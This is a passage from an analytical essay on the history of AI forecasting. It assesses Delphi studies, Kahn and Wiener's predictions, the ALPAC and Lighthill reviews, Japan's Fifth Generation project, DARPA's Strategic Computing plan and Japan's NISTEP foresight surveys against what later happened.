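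If the grammar has to be correct, the automation panel was about forty years too early. Systems of the 1970s relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, and they often garbled long sentences. Translation between widely spoken languages became consistently grammatical when developers switched to neural networks, as Google did in 2016. An even stricter standard would be the quality of an expert human translator. Language models now come close for much ordinary prose in the major languages, but quality is lower in languages with little written material. A publisher would also still hesitate to print a machine-translated novel without having it edited. By that standard, the forecast was at least fifty years too early or has yet to come true.

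Later reviewers have mostly judged the translation forecast generously. Gordon listed automated translation among the forecasts that were "on target". *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short article for RAND, also included it among the predictions that had come true. Neither mentions that the panel expected it by about 1972.

A reviewer can easily soften a forecast, as Gordon did when he credited the study with predicting "more reliable weather forecasts". The science panel had been asked about *reliable* forecasts, and almost any improvement would make forecasts *more* reliable. Gordon's list of big misses includes fusion power, limited weather control and a human landing on Mars, but not the IQ machine or household robots. He called the review cursory, so he may not have considered them.

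### Objections to the Delphi method

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged weaknesses in the study, and thought perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. Panellists had answered questions outside their expertise, and volunteers from other panels had diluted the answers further. One respondent complained that a single expert's opinion would be preferable to one watered down by incompetent guessers. Gordon and Helmer also accepted that they might have dismissed someone with an unusual but correct opinion by concentrating on the median, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority answers.

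They also warned that the study couldn't account for unexpected breakthroughs. Missing a breakthrough would normally make a forecast too late, but the AI forecasts were too early. The panellists seem to have assumed that researchers would solve some very hard problems more or less on schedule.

Gordon and Helmer defended their method by arguing that governments were already planning decades ahead and had to rely on somebody's intuition. They did not claim that the predictions were reliable, but thought that most of the method's faults were even worse in less systematic ways of consulting experts.

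This did not satisfy Harold Sackman, another RAND researcher. By 1974, other organisations had published hundreds of Delphi studies, and Japan's government had adopted the method for its national surveys. For *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique funded by the US Air Force, Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and compared the usual procedure with professional standards for questionnaires and psychological experiments.

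He found that organisers had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert, and cited considerable evidence that expert and lay opinions were often indistinguishable. He thought that panellists made snap judgements on complicated questions and that organisers presented the combined answers as a systematic prediction. He described the resulting agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Few organisers checked their panels' answers against independent evidence, so he saw no reason to trust that the answers were accurate. He recommended that governments, companies and other institutions stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it.

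Sackman wanted organisers to relate their panels to a defined population and to report the statistical precision of their results, as a pollster would. Gordon answered this well in his later account of the method. A Delphi panel is supposed to be knowledgeable, so it shouldn't be representative, and its results don't predict what a larger population or even another panel would say. He thought the value of a Delphi study lay in the ideas and arguments it produced.

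That answer helps an official who reads the arguments, but is less help to one who reads only the date, which is what Gordon and Helmer had asked their panels for. If two equally good panels could give different years for the same machine, a reader needs to know how far apart those years might be. The RAND study contains one example, a direct link between a human brain and a computer that would extend a person's intelligence. The science panel's median date was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and "never", and the automation panel's was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. The ten-year gap between the medians is small, but the ranges are so wide that this may be luck.

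Sackman's complaint that nobody had shown the forecasts to be accurate is harder to answer. Delphi's developers had done some testing. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) describes an experiment in which eight groups of about twenty students and graduates answered forty questions about the near future over two rounds. Delphi worked at least as well on the 32 questions with usable answers as it had in earlier experiments on almanac facts. This is fair evidence that feedback can help a group make short-range estimates, but it offers little evidence about forecasts of events twenty or thirty years away, where the whole group may share a wrong assumption that feedback can only reinforce.

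Sackman's case had gaps, and he admitted several of them. He had not read all the Delphi studies, and he called his conclusion that most of their results were probably invalid "suggested, but not proven". He also didn't compare Delphi with other forecasting techniques. Gordon and Helmer had argued only that Delphi was better than relying on intuition less systematically, so his critique does not refute their main argument. Accepting everything Sackman wrote would give a planner good reason to distrust a Delphi date, but no reason to think a single expert's date would be better.

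Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, tested the method another way, by asking contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts turned out to have been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. The finding of over-optimism is more convincing because people have some motive to be lenient when they review their own predictions. But only eight years had passed, so the review could test near-term dates much better than distant ones.

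### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known technology forecasts of the period came from two authors instead of a panel. Herman Kahn, a military strategist who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. The book was based on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded. Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. The forecasts all had the same deadline, and there were enough of them to calculate a rough success rate.

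In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to score each forecast on the list from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 a prediction that hadn't come true yet, 4 one that was simply wrong, and 5 one that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

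By this standard, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. A forecast could count as inaccurate even if most of the judges thought it had come true. For example, if five judges gave it a 2 and three gave it a 3, its average of 2.375 would miss the cut-off. Vague forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping physically fit, were especially likely to divide the judges.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, defence and transport. Three of the four highest-scoring forecasts were about cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The four lowest-scoring forecasts included two about human hibernation and one about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

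Albright attributed successful long-term forecasts to sustained improvement in an underlying technology. As computer components became cheaper and more capable, more people could afford to experiment with them, and their work led to further improvements. A forecaster who expected this to continue would have been right about many products.

The computing forecasts may also have been easier. Large companies already used computers in 1967, so predicting that most businesses would use them by 2000 took less foresight than predicting hibernation. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that nobody asked other experts at the time to estimate the likelihood of the same 100 innovations. Without that comparison, it is impossible to say how much skill the 80% represents.

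Muehlhauser also tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They may have expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive, or only thought that most were individually likely. But they described a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was likelier than everything on the second, they must have given each of the 100 innovations a probability above 83%.

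On that interpretation, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. If they gave every innovation a probability of 5/6, the lowest that fits, then with 45% coming true their Brier score would be 0.45 × (1/6)² + 0.55 × (5/6)² ≈ 0.39, considerably worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. It is hard to call something "very likely" by a stated date without predicting it, though they denied that their book attempted to predict any particular aspect of the future.

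The success of the computing forecasts does not extend to AI. Few items on the main list clearly required machine intelligence, and some of those were easy to fulfill. For example, Kahn and Wiener forecast "automated or more mechanized housekeeping", which a dishwasher would satisfy. They put "true" artificial intelligence on the second list, with the less likely possibilities. It had not arrived by 2000, but a probability between 17% and 83% is too vague for that to count for or against them. Still, they were right to treat it separately from the spread of computers, because machines could become much cheaper and more common without anyone finding out how to make them think.

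## What happened when governments planned AI research around dated goals?

Forecasters in the 1960s faced few consequences when they were wrong, because no budget depended on their forecasts. Governments funding AI research had more reason to check the results. Official reviews led to cuts in American machine translation research after 1966 and in British AI research after 1973. In the early 1980s, Japan and then the United States began ten-year programmes that had technical targets from the start.

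### Two reviews of what AI had delivered

By 1964, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had supported machine translation for about a decade. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had questioned Minsky's optimism in 1961.

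In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC reasoned that an agency could support research on automatic language processing if it was intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's work, or if it clearly promised early savings or better performance. The sponsors had mostly wanted practical results, so ALPAC compared machines with human translators instead of working from a list of missed dates.

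Machine translation performed poorly. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than human translations. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people who read human translations. Human translators were also plentiful. About 500 were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

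ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". That forecast is too vague to score, but the case for cutting the funding barely depended on it, because the whole government spent only about $13 million a year on translation and even a perfect machine could not have saved much.

In a letter printed with the report, Pierce recommended that the government spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. He wanted some of this work done on a large scale because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". Other scientists had asked him for a statement because they feared that the report, read alone, would end support for this research too. Their fear was reasonable because, according to Hutchins (1996), most funded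 research on language processing at the time aimed at full-scale translation, so it was hard to cut funding for translation without also cutting it for language research.

Nelson (1967) still counted a few government translation projects after the report, including ones at Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA, although histories often describe them all as cancelled. Pangeanic, a translation company, also lists Wayne State University and considers the report's impact partly exaggerated.

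Forecasts played a larger part in the British review. The Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and robot-building, which was supposed to connect the other two. He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain research, and thought robot-building had failed to connect them. He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. He thought programs succeeded only when people had supplied a great deal of knowledge about a narrow problem. Chess programs, for example, relied on human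 experts' rules for evaluating a position, and still played only like good amateurs at an English county club.

Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He answered that it would be wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out. Their record was a good reason to distrust the new dates, which did prove too early, but a weaker reason to distrust the research, since good researchers can misjudge how long their work will take.

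Lighthill also expected AI to break up over the next 25 years as its parts moved closer to the fields that used them. He thought general systems that could learn to handle a large body of knowledge were unlikely before the end of the century. No such system existed by 2000, and researchers on vision, speech and language did work largely apart for many years. But he was wrong to think that success would keep depending on detailed human knowledge of each problem. Neural networks that learned from examples later did well at translation, speech and handwriting with much less of that knowledge.

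Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected that the work Lighthill called a bridge was basic research aimed at finding general principles of intelligent behaviour. If so, researchers didn't have to justify it by showing that it helped the other two areas. Sutherland was right that this research had its own aim, but a funding council could still ask how much progress researchers had made towards it.

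Lighthill gave no costed recommendations, so the council had to decide what to cut. A later introduction to the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale. According to one history quoted by Muehlhauser, the government ended support at all but two universities. Historians disagree about whether the 1970s were a general "winter" for AI. The next major British effort followed a review in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey programme, which was partly a response to Japan.

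### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan. In 1982 it set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer deduces answers from them. According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, engineers would combine this with parallel processing, the use of many processors at once, and build a prototype by the end of the project. The prototype was supposed to perform 100 million logical inferences, or small steps of deduction, per second. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

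By June 1992, ICOT had built several parallel computers, a logic programming language called KL1, and an operating system with about 133,000 lines of KL1 code. The German logic researcher Wolfgang Bibel, who wrote one of the outside evaluations, reported that the machines had reached the speed target. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, explained that the verdict depended on who was judging:

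- An accountant would compare the results with the original plan. Bibel thought the project had met all its core milestones and dropped some less central ones.
- A journalist would compare them with what the public expected. Bibel thought that people had mistaken a broad vision in the first report for the final targets.
- An economist would look for commercial effects. On that test the project was a "total failure" so far, because its economic impact was close to zero.
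- A scientist would ask what the world would have been like without the project. By this standard, which Bibel preferred, it was an outstanding success.

Bibel based his scientific verdict partly on the project's software, which showed that a logic language could run everything from an operating system to a theorem prover. He also credited the project with training hundreds of Japanese researchers and prompting rival programmes abroad, including Alvey. The software is solid evidence of a technical achievement, but the other benefits are harder to assess because nobody knows what those researchers would otherwise have done. Bibel had known the project's leaders since 1979 and acknowledged that readers might consider him biased.

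Another logic programming researcher, Shapiro (1992), gives a less flattering account of how the evaluation worked. At a workshop attended by two MITI officials, members of what Shapiro called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for ICOT to continue. Shapiro joined them, but admitted that the project had shown only that its approach was practical, while supporters had hoped to prove it superior within ten years and to have commercial applications well on the way. He thought ICOT should have left applications to people who needed them. Most speakers considered the special hardware less important than the software, and some called the large investment in the hardware a mistake.

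These criticisms are more persuasive than the praise because they came from people who wanted ICOT to survive. MITI made the software free to use, and the project closed in March 1993.

The project failed mainly in comparison with what people had expected from it. Its speed target was easy to check, but speed doesn't make a machine intelligent, because a computer that performs 100 million inferences a second can still lack the knowledge to reach any interesting conclusions.

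### DARPA's Strategic Computing plan

The United States responded through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research. DARPA's Strategic Computing plan of October 1983 called for about $600 million over the first five years of a ten-year programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes how the plan got its dates.

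Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, parallel computers and AI software, and expected useful applications to follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would want to see military products and a timetable. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had colleagues rewrite the plan around three applications: an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the manager who outlined these applications looked for uses that seemed likely to become possible and would intrigue the armed services.

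Cooper still wanted dates. Kahn reluctantly agreed to provide them, on condition that the plan named no author. He asked experts where their fields might be in five or ten years with appropriate funding, and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. DARPA then combined their answers on common charts.

As a result, when an expert thought something might be possible by 1990, another team was counting on having it by then. If a vehicle needs three new components, and each has an independent 70% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three will be ready is 0.7³, or about 34%. An earlier version of the plan had admitted that success would depend on technological breakthroughs, which, as Roland and Shiman point out, nobody can schedule. Managers who didn't want to wait for breakthroughs would have to design their systems around existing technology, which would defeat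 much of the purpose.

In DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), planners imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that could travel 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h. An experimental university robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing to move one metre down a corridor. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the same calculations would have had to run 15,000 times faster, and open country is harder to interpret than a corridor. The planners gave two estimates of the computing power needed for the vehicle's vision. Their description of the vehicle put it at 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, and their description of the vision research put it at a trillion operations a second.

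The table compares three of the plan's dated objectives with the results.

| Objective | Date (fiscal year) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary, in fairly quiet conditions, after adapting to the speaker | 1988 | Researchers met this target. In 1988, Carnegie Mellon University's Sphinx system recognised about 1,000 words without adapting to the speaker, and got about 4% of words wrong when it could use a restrictive grammar. |
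| Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain from detailed descriptions of objects | 1990 | Researchers missed this target. In 1987 the land vehicle crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at about 3 km/h, using a laser scanner to avoid obstacles. |
| Understand streams of text and help several users to plan | 1993 | Researchers missed this target. Language models could do this in the 2020s. |

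The speech target was probably the easiest of the three to organise work around. Researchers already had systems that recognised words, and DARPA could test competing groups' systems on the same recordings and count the mistakes. Nobody had an equally clear way to tell whether a machine had understood a landscape or a stream of intelligence reports.

Dates for hardware could also be optimistic. In his draft of May 1983, Kahn promised machines that would perform 100 million logical inferences a second by 1990. Japan made this speed a central goal of a national project and reported reaching it in 1992.

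The pilot's assistant was tested in simulators but never entered service on a combat aircraft. Roland and Shiman credit the programme with significant technological successes but conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence.

### The warning of an "AI winter"

Computer scientists had doubts about the plan from the beginning. Roland and Shiman report that outside commentators welcomed the money but seemed to regard the exaggerated claims as DARPA's problem, and showed no concern that a failure might damage the whole field's reputation.

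Some AI researchers worried about this. In August 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He asked the audience to imagine that in five years Strategic Computing had collapsed because its vehicles didn't work, the Fifth Generation had led nowhere and every AI start-up had failed. Nobody could then get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurry to rename their projects. He said some people were calling this an "AI winter". He presented it as a worst case and thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to restrain their claims and educate the public.

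This was a forecast about the effects of other forecasts. A milder version of it came true, so McDermott's warning was more accurate than his reassurance. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed from 1987, and many AI companies failed or shrank. DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s, and some researchers began describing their work in other terms. But funding never disappeared, and Japan began another ten-year computing programme in 1992.

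It is less clear that disappointed expectations caused the downturn. Cheaper general-purpose computers had caught up with the specialised machines, and companies found large expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) expensive to maintain. Both problems would have hurt the industry even if nobody had made extravagant predictions. But high expectations had attracted much of the investment, so they probably made the downturn worse.

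### Did the dates do harm?

Roland and Shiman offer the best argument that dated goals set Strategic Computing up to fail. Cooper's applications required research to deliver specific products chosen in advance, which people in the programme came to call "point solutions". Researchers could use up their time and money pursuing one of these instead of following more promising results. Kahn thought it unrealistic to choose such precise goals before anyone knew which lines of research would work.

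Leaving out the dates would not have protected the research. American translation projects and British robot-builders had no official timetable like DARPA's, but they lost support because reviewers could still compare their results with human performance or with enthusiasts' claims. Work that missed its date was sometimes still useful. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits DARPA's land vehicle with the next major advance in driving outdoors without a human.

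In 2005, twelve years after the Strategic Computing plan was due to end, five driverless vehicles finished a 212 km desert course in a race organised by DARPA. One of the leading teams came from Carnegie Mellon, which had worked on vision for the original programme. But DARPA gave the teams a detailed list of satellite-navigation points to follow, and the vehicles had much better sensors and computers than those of the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of their success they owed to the earlier work.

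Even if the programmes paid off later and elsewhere, that doesn't show that dated goals helped, because almost any large research programme trains people who go on to do something useful. Showing that would require comparing the programme with the same money spent without dated goals, perhaps on Kahn's original proposal. Nobody made that comparison, and if Cooper was right about Congress, nobody could have, because Kahn's version would never have been funded.

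## How do government foresight exercises word and date AI capabilities?

While MITI was funding the Fifth Generation project, Japan's Science and Technology Agency was surveying experts on when they expected about a thousand technologies to arrive. It had run the survey roughly every five years since 1971, and NISTEP took over with the fifth in 1992. The dates were not binding. According to *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016), the government thought Japan lacked a strategic vision for science and technology while its economy was catching up with the industrialised nations, and it wanted companies and researchers to agree on priorities.

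### How NISTEP builds a survey

For the eleventh survey, in 2019, a steering committee of 11 people and seven field panels with 74 members chose the topics. According to MEXT, Japan's science ministry, they started with the previous survey's 932 topics and 895 active research areas, and added material from press releases, minutes of government councils and lists of publicly funded projects. They ended up with 702 topics, which NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) describes as research and development issues that the panels considered vital and expected to be realised by 2050.

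NISTEP then put the topics to experts online. NISTEP's *Preliminary Delphi Results of the 11th Foresight Survey* (2019) sets out the questions. Respondents rated each topic's importance to Japan and the country's international competitiveness in it, and picked the policies that would help. They also gave two dates:

- *Technical realisation* could happen anywhere in the world. It meant that the technology could perform as intended, for example because researchers in a laboratory could see how to develop it, or that scientists had explained the principle behind it.
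- *Social realisation* had to happen in Japan. It meant that people could use the technology as a product or service or, for some topics, that it was in widespread use. For topics that were not technologies, it could mean a new law or a social consensus.

These definitions are clearly better than the mixed wording of the RAND study. But the technical standard is low, since a laboratory can see how to develop something years before it works, and the social standard still changes from topic to topic.

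The dates also depended on there being no world war, catastrophic disaster or major change in international relations, as MEXT (2019) told a government committee. The Covid-19 pandemic began within a year, and NISTEP ran a follow-up survey in 2021. Koiwai (2026), a science journalist, reports that the importance score of a lightweight sensor for detecting infections rose from 1.00 to 1.44, on a scale from −2 to +2.

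NISTEP used the Delphi method, with 6,697 people answering the first round and 5,352 the second. Each person answered only some of the topics, and a typical AI topic received about 200 answers.

The second round usually makes little difference to the dates. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of the previous survey. The median moved in about a fifth of topics, generally to a date two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed to around five years in about half of the topics. Both changes were more common for social realisation and for distant events.

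A narrower range gives little reason for confidence, because the respondents had seen each other's answers but no new evidence. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) suggests that people who are unsure of an answer look for an "anchor", and that the group's average provides one. Respondents can also still disagree considerably. For a quantum computer with several hundred stable bits, the median answer in 2019 was 2035, but the middle half of the answers ran from 2030 to 2042.

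### From artificial brains to diagnostic tools

Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched all twelve surveys for topics containing "AI" or the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. They found none in the first three surveys and 13 in the fourth, in 1987. The next five surveys, through 2010, had 14, 10, 5, 1 and 0. The count then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. These topics made up about 1.2% of all topics in 1987 and about 5% in 2025.

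Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010. Panels choose their topics a few years before NISTEP publishes the results, so the number of AI topics lags each boom. This suggests that the number is a better measure of recent enthusiasm than of what will happen over the next thirty years.

The search also misses topics that involve AI without naming it. No topic in the 2010 survey mentioned AI, but one involved automated driving. In 2019, the ICT panel included a "technology for automatically generating" text, images and sound that people would find natural. This describes generative AI well, but it isn't among the 29 topics because it doesn't mention AI.

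Older topics often described a machine by its resemblance to a person or a brain. In 1987 and 1992, respondents gave dates for AI that imitated the brain's thought processes. From 1987 to 2001, they gave dates for a "hybrid" AI that joined electronic circuits to living cells, and from 1997 to 2005 for an "AI chip" that could understand emotions. Recent topics more often name a job for the machine to do. Medical examples include equipment that quickly identifies diseased tissue, a system that guides treatment and software that proposes new drug compounds.

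Practical topics are easier to judge, since doctors can test whether a device finds tumours but would struggle to test whether a chip understands emotions. Kishimoto and Tomizawa consider the contrast between the two booms clear, which is true in medicine, but the change is smaller in other fields. The 1987 survey already included robots for work in space and systems for landing aircraft safely, which were among the AI topics that respondents rated most important. The 2025 survey includes some ambitious topics, such as a general-purpose AI that outperforms experts, an AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment, and measures to deal with the arrival of AI that surpasses humans.

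### Which dates have events overtaken?

The table gives median dates from the 2019 survey for seven topics, in shortened wording.

| Topic | Technical realisation | Social realisation in Japan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the information someone wants from free-form text and conversation | 2026 | 2029 | Overtaken. Language models did this by 2023. |
| Generate text, images and sound that people find natural | 2027 | 2029 | Overtaken. Text and image generators were on sale by 2023, and convincing music followed soon afterwards. |
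| Do secretarial work such as managing budgets, scheduling large meetings and writing reports | 2027 | 2030 | Partly overtaken. AI agents can do most of these tasks, but few organisations let them control a budget. |
| Converse with people without seeming unnatural | 2028 | 2030 | Overtaken, at least for typed conversation. |
| Write, debug, verify and test programs automatically, greatly raising productivity | 2029 | 2032 | Mostly overtaken. AI agents write and test large programs, though people still check important ones. |
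| Automate most work, so that about 30% of the working generation does not work | 2032 | 2036 | This has not happened. |
| Reach a social consensus, backed by law, on relations between people and machines | 2035 | 2035 | This has not happened. |

CRDS's *New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research 2025* (2025), from a Japanese research funding agency's strategy centre, dates the breakthrough of generative AI to 2022. The 2019 respondents' eight-year forecast was therefore about five years too late, and their forecast for social realisation was about six years too late.

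Respondents also misjudged the importance of generating text, images and sound, ranking it ninth of the eleven topics in the survey's data science and AI section, with a score of 0.74. Extracting information from text came first, with 1.28. Developers ended up doing both with the same language models, which they also used for conversation and programming. The panel had listed these as separate technologies, and respondents could not indicate in the questionnaire that one invention might deliver several of them together.

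Some respondents probably did expect generative AI sooner. NISTEP offered five-year periods, so it must have calculated the median of 2027 from a point early in the period 2026–2030. The median could fall that early only if a good number of people chose "2025 or before" or "already realised". Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, considers it a general weakness of Delphi surveys that a median can hide a far-sighted minority. Her example is the cloning of livestock from body cells, which experts dated to 2015 in a survey conducted just before scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997.

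The twelfth survey covers the period to 2055. According to NISTEP's *Request to Take Part in the 12th Foresight Survey* (2024), eight panels drew up about 836 topics, and the two rounds were due to run between June and September 2024. *Scenario Survey of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi, 2025) gives social realisation dates for a few of the topics. In one, dated 2038, AI and robots create new jobs, make working patterns more varied and halve average working hours. In another, dated 2037, a foundation model (a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses) and new media devices record a person's experience, including their state of mind, so that others can share it in real time.

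It is too early to judge these dates, but the topic about work will be difficult to judge even in 2038, because it combines three outcomes and gives no baseline year for the halving of working hours. If AI creates new jobs and people keep working as long as before, evaluators will probably call the topic "partially realised".

The wording may also have affected how important the topic seemed. On Kishimoto and Tomizawa's 100-point scale, the 2019 topic, in which 30% of the working generation does not work, scored 62, while the 2025 topic, with new jobs and shorter hours, scored 86. Both describe machines taking over a large part of human work, but the 2019 wording suggests unemployment rather than leisure. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because other things changed between the surveys, notably the arrival of generative AI.

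AI did not dominate the latest survey's priorities. The five topics with the highest importance scores, according to Koiwai, concern battery recycling, urban flooding, river embankments, computer security and weather forecasting. Specialists in different fields scored different topics, so the ranking doesn't show that any one group considers battery recycling more important than AI.

### Did 70% of the forecasts come true?

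Unlike most forecasters, NISTEP has decades of old forecasts to check. Yokoo reports that expert panels reviewed the first five surveys in 2009 and found that around 70% of the topics had been realised. She concludes that the results are somewhat reliable.

*Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey*, published by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, separates the verdicts that panels reached about twenty years after each survey into fully realised, partially realised and not realised. A topic counted as partially realised if some of its content had come true, or if it looked realised from some points of view but not others.

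| Survey | Year of review | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey's accuracy depends largely on whether partially realized topics count. By 2009, only a tenth of its topics had fully come true, but about two-thirds had come true at least partially.

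The mix of topics changed between surveys, so the fall from 28% to 10% doesn't show that the experts were getting worse. Near-term topics made up 24% of the first survey and less than 2% of the fifth. The fifth survey's thirty-year horizon ran to 2020, and many of its topics were not yet due in 2009. The later surveys also had more topics about how widely people would use something, which reviewers tended to mark as partially realised because the answer depends on social conditions.

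Reviewers seem to have disagreed about what "partially" meant. In 1994, they judged 84% of the second survey's topics fully or partially realised. Cuhls reports 68% for the same survey, probably from a later review, since those results also cover the fourth survey. Existing technologies rarely disappear, so the later reviewers were most likely stricter.

The 70% figure also doesn't measure whether the dates were right. Yokoo says the reviewers did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it can be hard to say exactly when a technology was realised. If experts in 1971 expected something by 1980 and it arrived in 2005, the topic counts as a success. Yokoo's other results show that some dates were too late and others too early. Of the topics that experts had expected to be realised after the review, 20% to 30% had already been realised, at least partially. Experts in 1977 expected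 doctors to be able to prevent cancer from spreading by 1993, but each later survey that covered the subject gave a later date.

Even a much stricter count would be hard to interpret without a comparison. The panels choose topics they expect to come true, so a list written by sensible people with no special forecasting skill might also do fairly well.

#### The machine that thinks like a brain

In the 1992 survey, experts expected "artificial intelligence technology that mimics the thought process in the brain" by 2017. In 2009, reviewers judged this partially realised, and Yokoo lists it among thirteen topics realised more than five years early, all of them only partially.

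It's hard to see what had happened by 2009 to justify this. Artificial neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain, already existed when the experts dated the topic in 1992, so a lenient judge could have called it partially realised then. A stricter test of whether a machine imitates the brain's thinking would require knowing how the brain thinks, and the same reviewers judged that scientists had only partially explained the link between thought and nerve cell activity.

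The forecast could count as early, late or still unfulfilled today, because the topic is worded in terms of the process of thought, which nobody could check. Modern language models produce many of the same results as human thought, but researchers disagree about how similar the underlying processes are. A topic worded in terms of results would have been much easier to test.

A verdict of "not realised" can also become out of date. Experts in 1977 expected that by 1996 people would be able to program computers by voice. The 2009 reviewers found that this hadn't happened because there was little need for it. People can now describe a program aloud and have an AI system write it, so the need may have been greater than the reviewers thought.

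#### Later reviews, and an objection to all of them

NISTEP has continued to check its old topics, and *Evaluation of Long-Term Perspectives on S&T* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023) assessed topics twenty years after the surveys that included them. Using the same interval for each survey is fairer than the pooled figure of 70%, because by 2009 the 1971 topics had had 38 years to come true and the 1992 topics only 17. But the dates when topics came true are still missing. Reviewers would need to estimate them, even if only to within five years, to find out whether experts can tell a ten-year problem from a twenty-year one.

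Cuhls thinks this kind of scoring is a mistake. She calls direct evaluations of foresight "predictions" "nonsense", because surveys are meant to help people choose what to do. If a government reads a forecast, changes its priorities and stops supporting a technology, the forecast fails but the survey has served its purpose. A forecast can also come true because of the survey. Cuhls's example is the fax machine. In 1972, following the Delphi results, Japanese ministries clearly signalled that companies should bet on it.

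This is a good reason not to judge a survey only by its successes, but by the same reasoning NISTEP can't use the favourable figure of 70% as evidence of reliability. The objection is also weaker for the recent AI topics, because generative AI arrived early mainly through the work of American companies, and there is little sign that Japanese policy hastened or delayed it.

### Germany repeats the survey

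In the early 1990s, Germany's research ministry paid the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research to survey German experts, using Japan's survey as a model. It published the results in 1993, a year after the Japanese ones. South Korea ran its own survey soon afterwards. The German and Japanese teams then compared their experts' answers. According to Kuwahara and colleagues, experts in the two countries generally agreed on when important developments would happen, but differed on particular topics in ways that reflected national circumstances.

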